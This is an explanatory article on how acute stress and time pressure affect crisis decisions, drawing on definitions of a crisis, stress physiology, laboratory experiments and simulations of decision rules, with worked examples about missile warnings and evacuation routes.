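# Effects of acute stress and time pressure on crisis decision-making

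## What makes a crisis stressful, and how the effects are studied

Researchers on crisis decision-making study how leaders choose when they face a serious threat and have limited time to respond. Much of the early work dates from the Cold War, when a misjudgement in a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union could have led to nuclear war. Political scientists worked mainly from the records of past confrontations, while psychologists and physiologists put volunteers under stress in laboratories and measured how they thought and chose.

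A common claim is that acute stress and time pressure make decisions worse. Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand that a person perceives as threatening or hard to meet. People in these conditions are said to notice less, consider fewer alternatives and think less far ahead. If this is true, it matters for any government that may have to decide within hours whether to use force, and it would matter more in a conflict where automated systems act faster than people can review each step. The claim is difficult to test, partly because the meanings of "crisis", "stress" and "time pressure" vary between studies.

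### Two definitions of a crisis

The political scientist Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change the choice they face, and takes them by surprise. Many later researchers started from this definition. Hermann hypothesized that a government decides differently when all three conditions hold than when only one or two do.

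The North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 fits Hermann's definition of a crisis. President Truman first met his advisers about it on a Sunday evening and committed American ground forces early the following Friday. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also fits, although the deadline there was the point at which the missiles became operational. After that, the United States could hardly remove them without risking that the other side would launch some. Hermann classed the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in June 1961 separately, as a "deliberative" situation. American officials saw it as a grave threat, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been promising such a move for months and gave them six months to answer.

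Michael Brecher, who co-founded the International Crisis Behavior Project to collect systematic data on such confrontations, counted Berlin in 1961 as a crisis. His definition, from a 1979 article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), also has three conditions. A state's highest leaders must perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for response, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities.

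Brecher dropped surprise from his definition of a crisis because neither the Berlin ultimatum nor Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in 1967 surprised the leaders involved, but both put them under stress and changed how they made decisions. He also changed "short" time to "finite" time, because the Berlin crisis lasted three months and the 1967 crisis three weeks. He thought the leaders were responding to the knowledge that they could not put off a decision forever, however vague the deadline.

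According to *Crises in World Politics* (1982), a later article by Hermann and Robert Mason no longer treated surprise as a necessary condition of a crisis. Hermann's and Brecher's definitions still differ on the likelihood of war, which Brecher considered the most important addition. Brecher required at least even odds of war, but allowed that a jump from 10 to 30 per cent might affect leaders just as much. A financial panic or an epidemic could meet Hermann's conditions but not Brecher's.

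The choice of definition affects what the historical evidence can show. The latest International Crisis Behavior Project data, *Version 16*, cover 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, and 1,131 cases of a state involved in one. Many slow confrontations meet Brecher's conditions. A finding that leaders generally decided well in such a collection would therefore be weak evidence of how they decide in sudden emergencies like the one in Korea, where stress and haste were probably greatest. Both definitions include a perceived serious threat to important values and limited time to respond.

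### Stress without a deadline, and a deadline without stress

The everyday phrase "a stressful situation" conflates an event with a person's reaction to it. In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) warned against this, pointing out that threat depends on what a person thinks the situation means for things they value and is not a property of the situation itself. Two ministers can read the same cable, and only one of them may feel stress. Researchers therefore call the event or condition the stressor and distinguish it from the response it provokes.

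Time pressure is distinct from stress. Brecher described it as the time available relative to the time the problem needs. Officials with a firm 48-hour deadline can stay calm and feel hardly any time pressure if they need only 24 hours to resolve the problem, but they will feel it if they need 96. A volunteer who holds a hand in ice water for an experiment is under stress but has no decision to make or deadline to meet.

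Crises tend to combine stress and time pressure. George listed several features of a crisis that can arouse anxiety. Crises endanger the nation, as well as the leader's own reputation and self-respect. They often arrive unexpectedly and call for a quick decision, or leaders believe that they do. A long confrontation also exhausts people because it leaves them few chances to rest. A deadline can cause stress, but it also limits what even a calm person has time to do. When a hurried leader overlooks an option, the historical record alone will rarely show whether stress or lack of time was the cause.

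### From situation to choice

George described a chain of steps from a crisis to a decision. It starts with a situation, such as a neighbouring state moving troops to the border. The leader may or may not perceive this as a threat, since one leader may see a routine exercise where another sees the start of an invasion. Perceived threat produces anxiety or fear. How the leader copes with that feeling affects how the leader and the staff handle information, and the leader then makes a choice.

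George most wanted to add coping as a link between anxiety and decisions, because anxiety does not affect them directly. Three leaders could be equally anxious and cope differently. One may ask for more intelligence and make contingency plans, which would probably improve the decision. Another may persuade himself that nothing needs settling yet. A third may talk up one option and run down the others until the choice feels easy, which psychologists call bolstering. He may then decide sooner than necessary and lose the chance of further advice.

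George argued that denying a problem or blaming others for it can give a badly shaken person time to recover before dealing with it, as when Truman first blamed Republican opponents for China's entry into the Korean War and then turned to the problem itself. A crisis that demands an immediate response may not allow that time. This is one of the more persuasive reasons to expect stress and time pressure to do more harm together than separately.

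A bad decision in a crisis does not show that stress caused it, since any step in the chain from crisis to stress to bad decision may fail to occur. George noted that bureaucratic infighting can impair how information is handled, just as stress can. Difficult decisions can also create stress, when a leader must trade one important value against another or act without knowing the consequences. In such cases, the difficulty of the problem may have caused both the anxiety and the bad decision.

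### Adrenaline first, cortisol later

The body responds to stress in two overlapping waves. In the fast one, the brain activates the sympathetic nervous system, the network behind the "fight or flight" reaction, and the adrenal glands above the kidneys release adrenaline. The slower one is a chain of hormonal signals from the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, to the pituitary gland and then to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol. Cortisol helps free up energy to cope with the stressor. It also damps its own production, so its level gradually returns to normal.

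Becker and Rohleder (2019), in *Time course of the physiological stress response to an acute stressor*, measured both waves in 33 healthy adults with an average age of 24. The volunteers held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes and gave saliva samples before and afterwards. An enzyme that tracks the fast response had risen by the time the hand came out and was at its lowest ten minutes later. Cortisol had not changed by then, and peaked 20 minutes after the test ended. In ten of the 33, cortisol did not rise by more than 10 per cent, so an average for a "stressed" group can include many people whose slower response barely changed.

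Cortisol can enter the brain, whereas adrenaline acts on it only indirectly. Some of cortisol's effects appear within minutes, while others work by changing gene activity and take about an hour to appear. Krugers and Joëls (2025) reviewed the evidence in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*. They concluded that in the first 15 minutes or so, people become more vigilant and fall back on simple, habitual strategies, while more complex thinking is temporarily weaker. More than an hour after the stressor, people shift towards flexible, goal-directed thinking. The review draws mainly on experiments with male animals, so these times are a rough guide for people.

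Even a rough guide suggests that stress has no single effect on decisions. An officer with ten minutes to judge a missile warning would decide during the early phase, while a cabinet that meets two hours after bad news might be in the later one. In a crisis that lasts for days, new shocks arrive before the response to earlier ones has faded, and Krugers and Joëls emphasize that earlier stress alters how the brain reacts to the next challenge. Most experiments test people once, shortly after one brief stressor, so they are closer to the officer's case than to the cabinet's.

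### How laboratories produce stress

The best-known laboratory method is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview designed to cause stress. *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect* (2025) used a typical version. Participants had three minutes to prepare, then spoke for five minutes about their strengths and qualifications to two judges in white coats, who gave no response. They then had to count backwards aloud from 2081 in steps of 13 for five minutes, a task they had not been told about in advance. Anyone who made an error had to start again, and the judges urged everyone to be faster and more accurate, however well they were doing. Participants believed that experts would later study a video of their performance, and they did not know how long the test would last.

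The test works largely through the prospect of other people's judgement, which Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015) call social-evaluative threat in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*. *Machine learning-based detection of acute psychosocial stress from body posture and movements* (2024) supports this with a comparison in which the standard test raised cortisol and anxiety. A friendly version produced no significant rise in cortisol and participants' negative feelings eased, so the laboratory visit itself evidently did not cause the stress.

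In the simpler cold pressor test, participants hold a hand or forearm in very cold water for as long as they can, up to a limit of a few minutes. Many researchers now add an element of social judgement. In *Pre-Learning Stress That Is Temporally Removed from Acquisition Impairs Fear Learning* (2023), the stressed group used water at 0 to 2 °C and was falsely told that a camera was recording their faces, while a control group used lukewarm water. Of the 93 people in the cold-water group, 22 pulled their hand out before the three-minute limit. The plain cold pressor test has a weaker effect on cortisol and mood than the Trier test, according to *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024), a review of earlier experiments.

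Cold water tests involve pain but no deadline. The Trier test combines fear of judgement with constant demands for speed, so it does not separate stress from time pressure, although the decision task often comes afterwards. The usual measures of stress also do not agree very well. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only about a quarter of Trier test studies found a significant correlation between cortisol response and self-reported stress. Studies that define stress by hormones may therefore group people quite differently from studies that rely on questionnaires.

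### The inverted U

Researchers often describe the relation between stress and performance as an upside-down U. As stress rises from a low level, performance improves, because a sense of threat makes people more alert and more thorough in looking for information. Beyond some point, more stress makes performance worse. Performance also depends on how long the stress lasts, not only on how intense it is.

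George accepted the general pattern but thought it had limited practical use. The turning point differs between people and, for the same person, between tasks. It can even change from one occasion to the next on the same task. It also depends on whether the person works in a group, and on the group's members, leadership and usual way of making decisions.

The ice-water experiment is a small example of how much the task matters. Becker and Rohleder had volunteers memorise lists of 15 words. Straight after the cold water, the volunteers recalled more words from the end of each list, which the researchers interpreted as better working memory. Twenty minutes later, the volunteers recalled fewer words from the beginning, which the researchers interpreted as worse long-term memory. The experiment had no unstressed comparison group, so practice or tiredness may explain part of these changes, but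 the later decline appeared only in people whose cortisol had risen.

A deeper problem is that the curve can fit almost any result, so it predicts very little about how a particular leader will perform on a given day. Researchers can conclude after a crisis that stress was moderate if the leader performed well and too high if the leader performed badly. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would need to measure stress separately from performance and know in advance where the turning point lies. George saw little prospect of reliable outward signs of harmful stress, and observed that case studies of past crises cannot easily distinguish moderate from acute stress.

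Laboratory experiments may also overstate or understate how much stress harms leaders' decisions. George and the political scientist Ole Holsti cautioned in 1975 that the subjects of stress experiments are usually students, who are younger and less experienced than political leaders. Few of the experiments involved problems as complex as those of foreign policy, and many tested people alone, without the advisers and organisations that both support and constrain leaders. Most people who reach high office have also had long practice making hard decisions under strain. These differences suggest that experiments may exaggerate the harm. But participants can stop at any time and their mistakes have no serious consequences, while leaders in a crisis face far higher stakes for far longer, often with little sleep, so the experiments could just as well understate it.

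## How acute stress narrows attention

Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, proposed that strong emotion reduces the range of cues a person uses. A cue is any information that someone could act on, such as a reading on a dial or a colleague's tone of voice. Researchers now call this effect attentional narrowing. Much of the case that stress harms decisions depends on Easterbrook's hypothesis.

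Narrowed attention can improve performance before it impairs it. A calm person takes in many cues, including some irrelevant to the task. As emotion rises, the irrelevant cues drop out first and performance improves. If attention keeps narrowing, relevant cues drop out too, and performance falls. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) quotes Easterbrook's suggestion that each task has "an optimal range of cue utilization". Strong emotion should therefore improve performance on a task that depends on one cue and impair it on a task that depends on many. A robbery victim whose attention fixes on the gun may be quicker to get out of its way, but will struggle to describe the robber's face.

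Diamond and colleagues think the hypothesis helps explain why the inverted U appears on hard tasks but not on easy ones. In an experiment by Yerkes and Dodson, mice learned to tell black from white faster as the electric shocks for errors grew stronger, but learned to tell black from grey best with medium shocks. The hypothesis fits this result only loosely, because telling black from grey takes finer judgement than telling black from white but does not obviously take more cues.

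### Six indicators of an attack

Suppose an official must judge whether a neighbouring state has launched missiles. Two indicators are prominent: a radar screen shows incoming tracks, and an intercepted message appears to order a launch. Four others are easier to miss. A second radar shows nothing, the maintenance log lists a software test on the first radar that morning, the neighbour's bombers are still parked, and its president is attending a public ceremony.

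Before seeing the indicators, the official puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 100. Each indicator multiplies those odds by its likelihood in a real attack divided by its likelihood in a false alarm. Suppose the tracks multiply the odds by 50 and the message by 10, while the second radar divides them by 10, the log by 5, and the bombers and the ceremony by 2 each. If the indicators are independent, the official's estimate changes as follows when the four that lower the odds drop out one by one.

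| Indicators still in use | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1 to 40 | 2% |
| All but the ceremony | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Tracks, message, second radar and log | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Tracks, message and second radar | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Tracks and message only | 5 to 1 | 83% |

The official reasons correctly at every step but reaches a badly wrong conclusion, because all the evidence against an attack was in the quiet indicators the official missed. Mild stress might have helped the official ignore the ringing phones and the television in the corner. If the quiet indicators had also pointed to an attack, missing them would have changed the official's confidence but not the conclusion.

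### Stress chemicals and the prefrontal cortex

The usual biological explanation for narrowing centres on the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps people hold information in mind and keep their attention on a goal. Stress raises levels of noradrenaline, a close chemical relative of adrenaline. Polyanska, in *How Arousal Influences Decision Making Under Perceptual Uncertainty*, describes it as aiding the brain's sensory areas and the amygdala while impeding the firing of prefrontal cells. The amygdala helps to process new and emotional stimuli. Cortisol also binds to receptors in both the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, according to Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*

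On this account, the prefrontal cortex normally keeps attention on whatever the task requires. When stress weakens that control, attention goes to whatever stands out. The official may intend to check all six indicators and still keep looking back at the radar screen.

Studies of brain activity under stress have had mixed results. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) noted in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* that one team had found less activity than usual in part of the prefrontal cortex when stressed people did a memory task, while two other teams had found more.

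Cortisol alone cannot explain the effects of stress. Shields and colleagues compared experiments on stress with experiments in which volunteers received cortisol as a drug. Stress made people worse at switching between rules and ignoring distractions, but the drug did neither, even though a fairly small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as a stressful experience does. With a longer delay before testing, working memory got better after the drug but worse after stress, although the delay after stress no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for how well each study was controlled. Other stress chemicals probably contribute, and brooding might too, if volunteers are still thinking about a humiliating mock interview when the test begins.

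Working memory is impaired mainly in the first 10 minutes after stress and again after more than 25 minutes, according to Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025) in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*.

### Tests of memory, flexibility and inhibition

The effects on behaviour are better documented. In a meta-analysis, Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants to examine how stress affects three executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and pursue goals. Their measure, g, is the difference between the average scores of stressed and unstressed groups, in standard deviations. A negative g means stressed people did worse.

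| Ability | What it involves | Effect of stress (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between rules or ways of thinking | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Inhibition, all tests | Both kinds below | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
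| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual action | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

These effects are small. If scores follow a normal curve, a g of −0.20 puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. Stress impaired working memory mainly on tests that put a heavy load on it, where g was −0.30. On lighter tests, g was −0.05, too close to zero to count as an effect. Shields and colleagues estimated a g of −0.52 for heavy loads in the best-controlled studies, or about the 30th percentile. The flexibility result is much less certain because it comes from six studies with 280 people.

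The findings on cognitive inhibition matter most for Easterbrook's hypothesis. On average, stress made people worse at ignoring distractions, when they should have become better if stress helps people exclude irrelevant cues. Shields and colleagues concluded that stress weakens control over thoughts while strengthening control over actions, which would suit someone about to fight or flee. The findings fit the idea that salient things capture a stressed person's attention, but they give little support to the claim that narrowing helps at first.

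The result depends on how the researchers sorted the tests. Dang (2017), in the commentary *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that they had counted repeating a list of digits as a test of cognitive inhibition in the meta-analysis, although psychologists generally use it to measure memory. After Dang re-sorted the tests, the gain in response inhibition fell to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, and only four studies of cognitive inhibition remained. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original sorting, arguing that repeating digits depends mainly on freedom from distraction, but agreed that the effect of stress on inhibition was unresolved.

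The labels affect how a result is interpreted. In 2003, Chajut and Algom tested people on the Stroop task, which typically involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Stressed people did clearly better, with a g of 0.61, the largest gain among the inhibition studies that Dang listed. Both sides of the dispute count this as response inhibition, but Chajut and Algom called their article "Selective attention improves under stress" and read the result as evidence for the helpful half of Easterbrook's hypothesis.

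Later meta-analyses only partly agree with the 2016 results. In *The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Memory and Cognitive Ability*, McManus, Talmi and colleagues (2020) reviewed 51 studies of social stressors and found worse performance on tests of executive function but no overall effect on working memory. Mikneviciute and colleagues pooled experiments on healthy adults with an average age of at least 60. Stress had no clear effect on their executive functions (g = 0.07), and their working memory was, if anything, slightly better (g = 0.16, interval −0.01 to 0.33).

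The results for older adults are important because many national leaders are over 60. Only one study in the 2016 meta-analysis tested older adults, and in nearly all the others the average age was between 18 and 29. Mikneviciute and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the difference, including less sensitive cortisol receptors in older brains and better control of emotions. They had few studies, so their results give more reason to doubt that the earlier figures apply to leaders than to think that leaders are immune to stress.

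Newer experiments have also produced conflicting results on cognitive flexibility. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement after stress, while *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* reports a decline only in men. Outside the laboratory, *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reports that military cadets scored better on one test after parachute jumps. The test measured fairly basic skills, such as searching and processing items in sequence, which stress may leave largely intact.

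### Choosing a job candidate under stress

Tests of executive function measure abilities that people use to make decisions, not the decisions themselves. Wichary and Rieskamp (2011), in *Probabilistic inferences under emotional stress*, came closer to measuring decisions by studying how stressed people gathered information before a choice. They asked 41 psychology students in Kraków to pick the most productive of four job candidates in each of 56 trials, with new candidates each time. The students could uncover each candidate's scores on six cues, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. Before each choice, the stressed group saw a photograph for two seconds of, for example, a car accident or a mutilated body, while the control group saw a neutral picture.

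The cues differed in validity, or how often a cue led to the right choice when it singled out one candidate. The best cue had a validity of 82 per cent and the weakest 44 per cent, while guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the first quarter of the experiment, stressed students spent 5.2 per cent of their viewing time on the weakest cue, compared with 11.6 per cent in the control group. Stressed students also divided their time more closely according to the cues' validity.

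Stress also changed how some of the students chose. Wichary and Rieskamp compared each student's choices with two strategies. In "take-the-best", a person decides by the most valid cue and uses the next only to break a tie. In the other, a person weights all six cues by their validity and adds them up. Take-the-best matched the choices better for half of the stressed students but only 28 per cent of the control group.

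However, stressed students opened about as many boxes as the control group and took about as long, so in this experiment narrowing meant that they divided their attention differently among a similar number of boxes. In a later article, summarised on a University of Basel page, Wichary, Rui Mata and Rieskamp reported a more limited search under stress. They also used skin conductance to check that the pictures had aroused people.

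It is unknown whether narrowing made the choices worse. Wichary and Rieskamp did not report how often either group picked the right candidate, and Mata described it as an open question when searching less can lead to good decisions. Narrowing may have done little harm, because the weakest cue added little and the control group also came to neglect it, giving it 7.4 per cent of their time by the last quarter. Stressed students seem to have neglected it from the start, as calm students learned to do through practice. The sample was small, and the researchers dropped five people from the stressed group because their anxiety had not risen enough. Dropping them may make the effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary group.

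### Which cues count as salient

Stressed students in Kraków focused on the most valid cues. All the cues were numbers from 1 to 5, so none was much more noticeable than the rest. The official in the missile example focuses on the most noticeable indicators, which are misleading. Easterbrook's hypothesis can describe both cases because "central" cues may mean either the most relevant ones or the most noticeable ones. Narrowing attention to the relevant cues is often sensible, but it is dangerous to focus on noticeable cues when they are unreliable.

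Researchers often decide which cues were salient only after seeing what people attended to. *Conditions under which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates* illustrates the problem. Arousal might narrow the attention of someone on a high ledge to bodily sensations, to the view below or to both, and any of these results would fit the hypothesis that attention narrows to salient cues. Historians have the same problem, since they can describe as salient any telegram a leader dwelt on. A proper test would rank the cues by prominence beforehand, perhaps by asking calm people which they notice first, and then check whether stressed people stop noticing the least prominent ones first.

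It is also unclear what causes the narrowing. *Myths of trauma memory* describes the view that horrific violence and similar sights are "attention magnets", which draw the eye and cause the emotion at the same time, so the emotion need not be what narrows attention. The Kraków experiment partly answers this objection, because the photograph came before the choice and did not compete with the cues on the screen. Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, add that the common version of the hypothesis attributes narrowing to arousal in general, whereas Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw. The attention of an angry leader who is eager to strike back might therefore not narrow in the same way as that of a frightened one.

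When attention does narrow, the harm depends on what the decision requires. Grob, Ehlers and Schwabe (2023), in *Strong but Fragmented Memory of a Stressful Episode*, showed 122 people a series of items during a stressful or a calm episode and tested them a day later. The stressed group remembered single items better but made less use of the items' order. Stress may therefore do little damage to a decision that depends on one unmistakable warning, but more to one that depends on how a dozen reports fit together.

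## How time pressure changes the way people decide

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, described three adjustments that people make when they are short of time. They can do the same work faster, filter by examining only the most important information, or switch to a simpler rule, such as taking whichever option is best on the attribute that matters most.

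Filtering resembles the narrowing that Easterbrook attributed to strong emotion, but a calm person may filter deliberately to save time.

### Three ways out of a city

Suppose a government must evacuate its citizens from a city as fighting approaches, and can send them by road, air or sea. Officials have scored each route from 1 to 10 on four attributes, where a higher score is always better, and have weighted each attribute by importance.

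| Route | Safety (weight 4) | Capacity (weight 3) | Speed (weight 2) | Cost (weight 1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 58 |
| Air | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 48 |
| Sea | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 73 |

In full weighing, an official multiplies every score by its weight, adds up the results for each route and picks the highest total. This takes 12 multiplications, 9 additions and 2 comparisons, or 23 steps, not counting reading the numbers. An official who uses only the attribute with the largest weight needs 3 comparisons to identify it as safety and 2 more to find the safest route, or 5 steps. Both methods pick the sea route.

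Suppose time runs out after 15 steps. An official doing full weighing in the order of the table has totalled and compared the road and air routes but has not started on the sea route. The best option so far is the road, which is the least safe of the three. The official using the simpler rule finished ten steps earlier with the right answer.

The official would have time for full weighing only by working about one and a half times as fast. Filtering is a compromise in which an official who already knows that safety and capacity matter most ignores speed and cost, and weighs the rest in 11 steps. The totals are then 37 for road, 33 for air and 59 for sea.

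Choosing on safety alone can also go wrong. If a local truce raises the air route's safety score from 6 to 9, its weighted total rises to 60, still well below the sea route's 73 because the aircraft carry few people at high cost. But air is now the safest route by one point, so an official who looks only at safety will choose it, even without time pressure. Filtering still gives the right answer, with 59 for sea and 45 for air. Choosing on one attribute is risky when the option that is slightly better on it is much worse on the others.

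Counting the steps in a decision measures mental effort fairly well. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, trained people to use six decision rules on problems such as choosing between job candidates. The number of steps, weighted by type, predicted well how long people took and how much effort they reported.

### When simple rules beat full weighing

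Payne and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare ten decision rules on thousands of random problems, with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. They represented time pressure as a limit of 50, 100 or 150 steps, including reading steps. Weighing every attribute of every option took about 28 steps for the smallest problems and 400 for the largest. When the program ran out of steps, it chose the best option found so far or, under rules that work by discarding options, picked at random from those left.

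The researchers scored each rule by how far it improved on a random choice:

score = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

An option's value is its weighted total, so full weighing always scores 1 when completed, and guessing averages 0. In the original evacuation problem, choosing the road would score about −0.1, slightly worse than guessing.

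The table gives the scores for four of the rules. Under "equal weights", a person ignores the weights and adds up each option's scores. Under "elimination by aspects", a person sets a minimum for the attribute with the largest weight, discards every option below it, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option remains. These results come from problems in which one option could be worse than another on every attribute.

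| Rule | Uneven weights, 150 steps | Uneven weights, 50 steps | Similar weights, 150 steps | Similar weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Weightiest attribute only | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Equal weights | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

With 150 steps, full weighing matched or beat every other rule. With 50, it did worse than all three simple rules in the table because it ran out of steps on the larger problems, having evaluated some options thoroughly and others not at all. Payne and colleagues concluded that under severe time pressure it is better to examine every option briefly than to examine a few carefully.

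No simple rule was best in every case. Choosing by the most important attribute worked well when it mattered much more than the rest, while weighting all attributes equally worked well when they were about equally important. Accepting the first option that met a minimum on every attribute never scored above 0.38, and people may also use this rule when they have no deadline.

The simulations probably make deciding look easier than it is in a crisis. Every problem supplied the options, scores and weights, whereas officials planning a real evacuation would spend much of their time finding out how safe the road is. The simulations also assumed that every step took the same amount of time. They give good reason to think a simple rule can be the sensible choice under a deadline, but a hurried person still has to pick one that suits the problem.

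### What people did with 15 seconds

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in this way. Sixteen Duke University students each made 40 choices among four gambles, half of them with a 15-second limit. In pilot tests without a limit, people had taken about 50 seconds. As in the Kraków experiment, students uncovered the information (here, payoffs and probabilities) one box at a time, so the computer could record what they looked at and for how long.

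Students opened an average of 17 boxes per choice under the time limit, compared with 35 without it. They spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67. They were also slightly more selective, giving 40 per cent of their viewing time to the most likely outcome instead of 37 per cent.

The evidence that the students switched rules is weaker. A person who weighs all the information tends to study one gamble at a time, while a person using a rule like elimination by aspects compares all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next. The students moved slightly towards the second pattern, but the change fell just short of statistical significance. They did divide their time more unevenly between the outcomes, as people using a simpler rule would.

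Another ten students, given 25 seconds, sped up and may have filtered slightly, but showed no sign of switching rules. Payne and colleagues suggested that people first work faster, then filter, and change rules only if that is not enough. This order is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups, and a study could easily miss a modest change of rule among ten people.

In the 15-second experiment, practice removed the harm from the deadline after about 20 choices. In the first half, students scored 0.33 under the limit and 0.63 without it, on a scale like the one in the simulations. In the second half, they scored 0.63 under the limit and 0.61 without it. Air traffic controllers can get this kind of practice, but a head of government may face a particular kind of crisis only once.

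Experienced managers report similar adjustments. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, asked 220 managers and other professionals to describe a recent decision made under time pressure. The most common responses were filtering and working longer hours, followed by relying on intuition. Speeding up and involving other people were less common, and managers seldom ignored the deadline or tried to renegotiate it.

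Managers who used one adjustment more also tended to use the others more. This suggests that they combine adjustments instead of exhausting one before trying the next, although the survey relied on memory and did not record the order. The survey also suggests that leaders can often give part of a problem to someone else or ask for more time, which laboratory experiments usually rule out.

### Stress and a deadline together

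*Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) combined stress with a time limit, whereas the Duke study gave students a deadline without trying to make them anxious. The 42 participants, mostly university students, came to the laboratory on two days. On one day they went through the Trier Social Stress Test. On the other they did a harmless version, in which they talked about their hobbies and counted upwards in steps of 15. About half had the stressful session first.

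After each version, participants made 72 decisions about packing a knapsack. Each problem showed eight items with their weights and values, a weight limit and a target value. Participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination of items would reach the target without exceeding the limit, and then answered yes or no. In one example, with a limit of 80 kilograms and a target of $158, the answer is yes because five of the items together weigh 75 kilograms and are worth $165. Each problem has a correct answer that does not depend on the person's taste for risk, unlike a choice between gambles.

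The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose cortisol clearly rose in response to the stress test. They answered 79.5 per cent of the problems correctly. For each additional standard deviation of cortisol, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points and the chance of using the full 40 seconds rose by 1.7 points.

Higher cortisol reduced accuracy mainly on the trials that ran out of time, which made up 36 per cent of the total. On those trials, each standard deviation increase in cortisol lowered accuracy by 4.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 6.9). On the others it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant.

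This would be direct evidence that stress and time pressure do more harm together than separately, as one would expect from George's account of coping. However, Doroc and colleagues found the interaction post hoc, after noticing a possible link in the data, and had not preregistered the study. They also did not randomly assign which trials would run out of time. A participant who lost concentration could have answered both late and incorrectly without the deadline causing the error. A proper test would randomly assign both stressed and calm people to a short or long time limit.

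Most of the errors were mistaken "no" answers. On trials that ran out of time, people with higher cortisol were more likely to answer no. When the correct answer was yes, accuracy in the stress session was 82 per cent on trials finished in time and 57 per cent on those that ran out of time, not much better than guessing. Someone who has not found a workable combination by the deadline may well conclude that there is none. Negotiators in a crisis could make the same mistake about a compromise they had no time to find.

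Doroc and colleagues had predicted that stress would impair performance more on harder problems, but among the 27 participants whose cortisol had clearly risen, the impairment was similar on easy and hard ones. When they included participants whose cortisol had not clearly risen, the impairment was concentrated in the hard problems, but only on one of three measures of stress.

In the eye-tracking data, stressed people who ran out of time appeared to look at more items and spend less time on each, which is closer to scattered than narrowed attention. Only the increase in items looked at held up in the fuller statistical analysis, and the eye-tracking results depended on which session came first.

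### Who misses the deadline

Many experiments on time pressure leave out people who fail to answer in time. This can badly distort the results if those people decide differently from everyone else.

In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2018), 379 people at a laboratory in Munich made two similar sets of 24 choices between gambles. They had ample time for one set and a total of 200 seconds for the other. One choice counted for payment, and participants who had not answered it received its worst possible outcome. Ninety people missed a deadline under time pressure.

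With ample time, those 90 took longer than the others (324 seconds on average, compared with 221) and made better choices, with an expected loss of €1.08 against €1.21. Even under time pressure, they did better on the early choices that nearly everyone reached. But they then ran short of time and lost far more on the questions they left unanswered than they had gained by choosing carefully.

How harmful time pressure appears therefore depends on which people are counted. The table uses the average expected loss per choice and treats unanswered choices as the worst outcome.

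| People counted | Loss with ample time | Loss under time pressure | Apparent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 379 in both conditions | €1.18 | €1.47 | €0.29 |
| The 289 who met the deadlines, in both conditions | €1.21 | €1.22 | €0.01 |
| All 379 with ample time, but only the 289 under pressure | €1.18 | €1.22 | €0.04 |

The last row simulates an experiment that gives only one group the deadline and drops the people who miss it. Most of the €0.04 comes from removing careful people from the hurried group, since the 289 who met the deadlines hardly changed. The €0.29 figure includes everyone, but much of it reflects the heavy penalty for not answering, so a milder penalty would have made time pressure look less harmful.

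Kocher and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of time pressure and risk. Some found that hurried people avoid risk more, and others found that they avoid it less. Six of the studies had potential selection problems because people missed the time limit, and it was unclear whether two others did. Most of the rest avoided these problems only by setting limits so loose that they created little pressure. Just one study was clearly free of both weaknesses.

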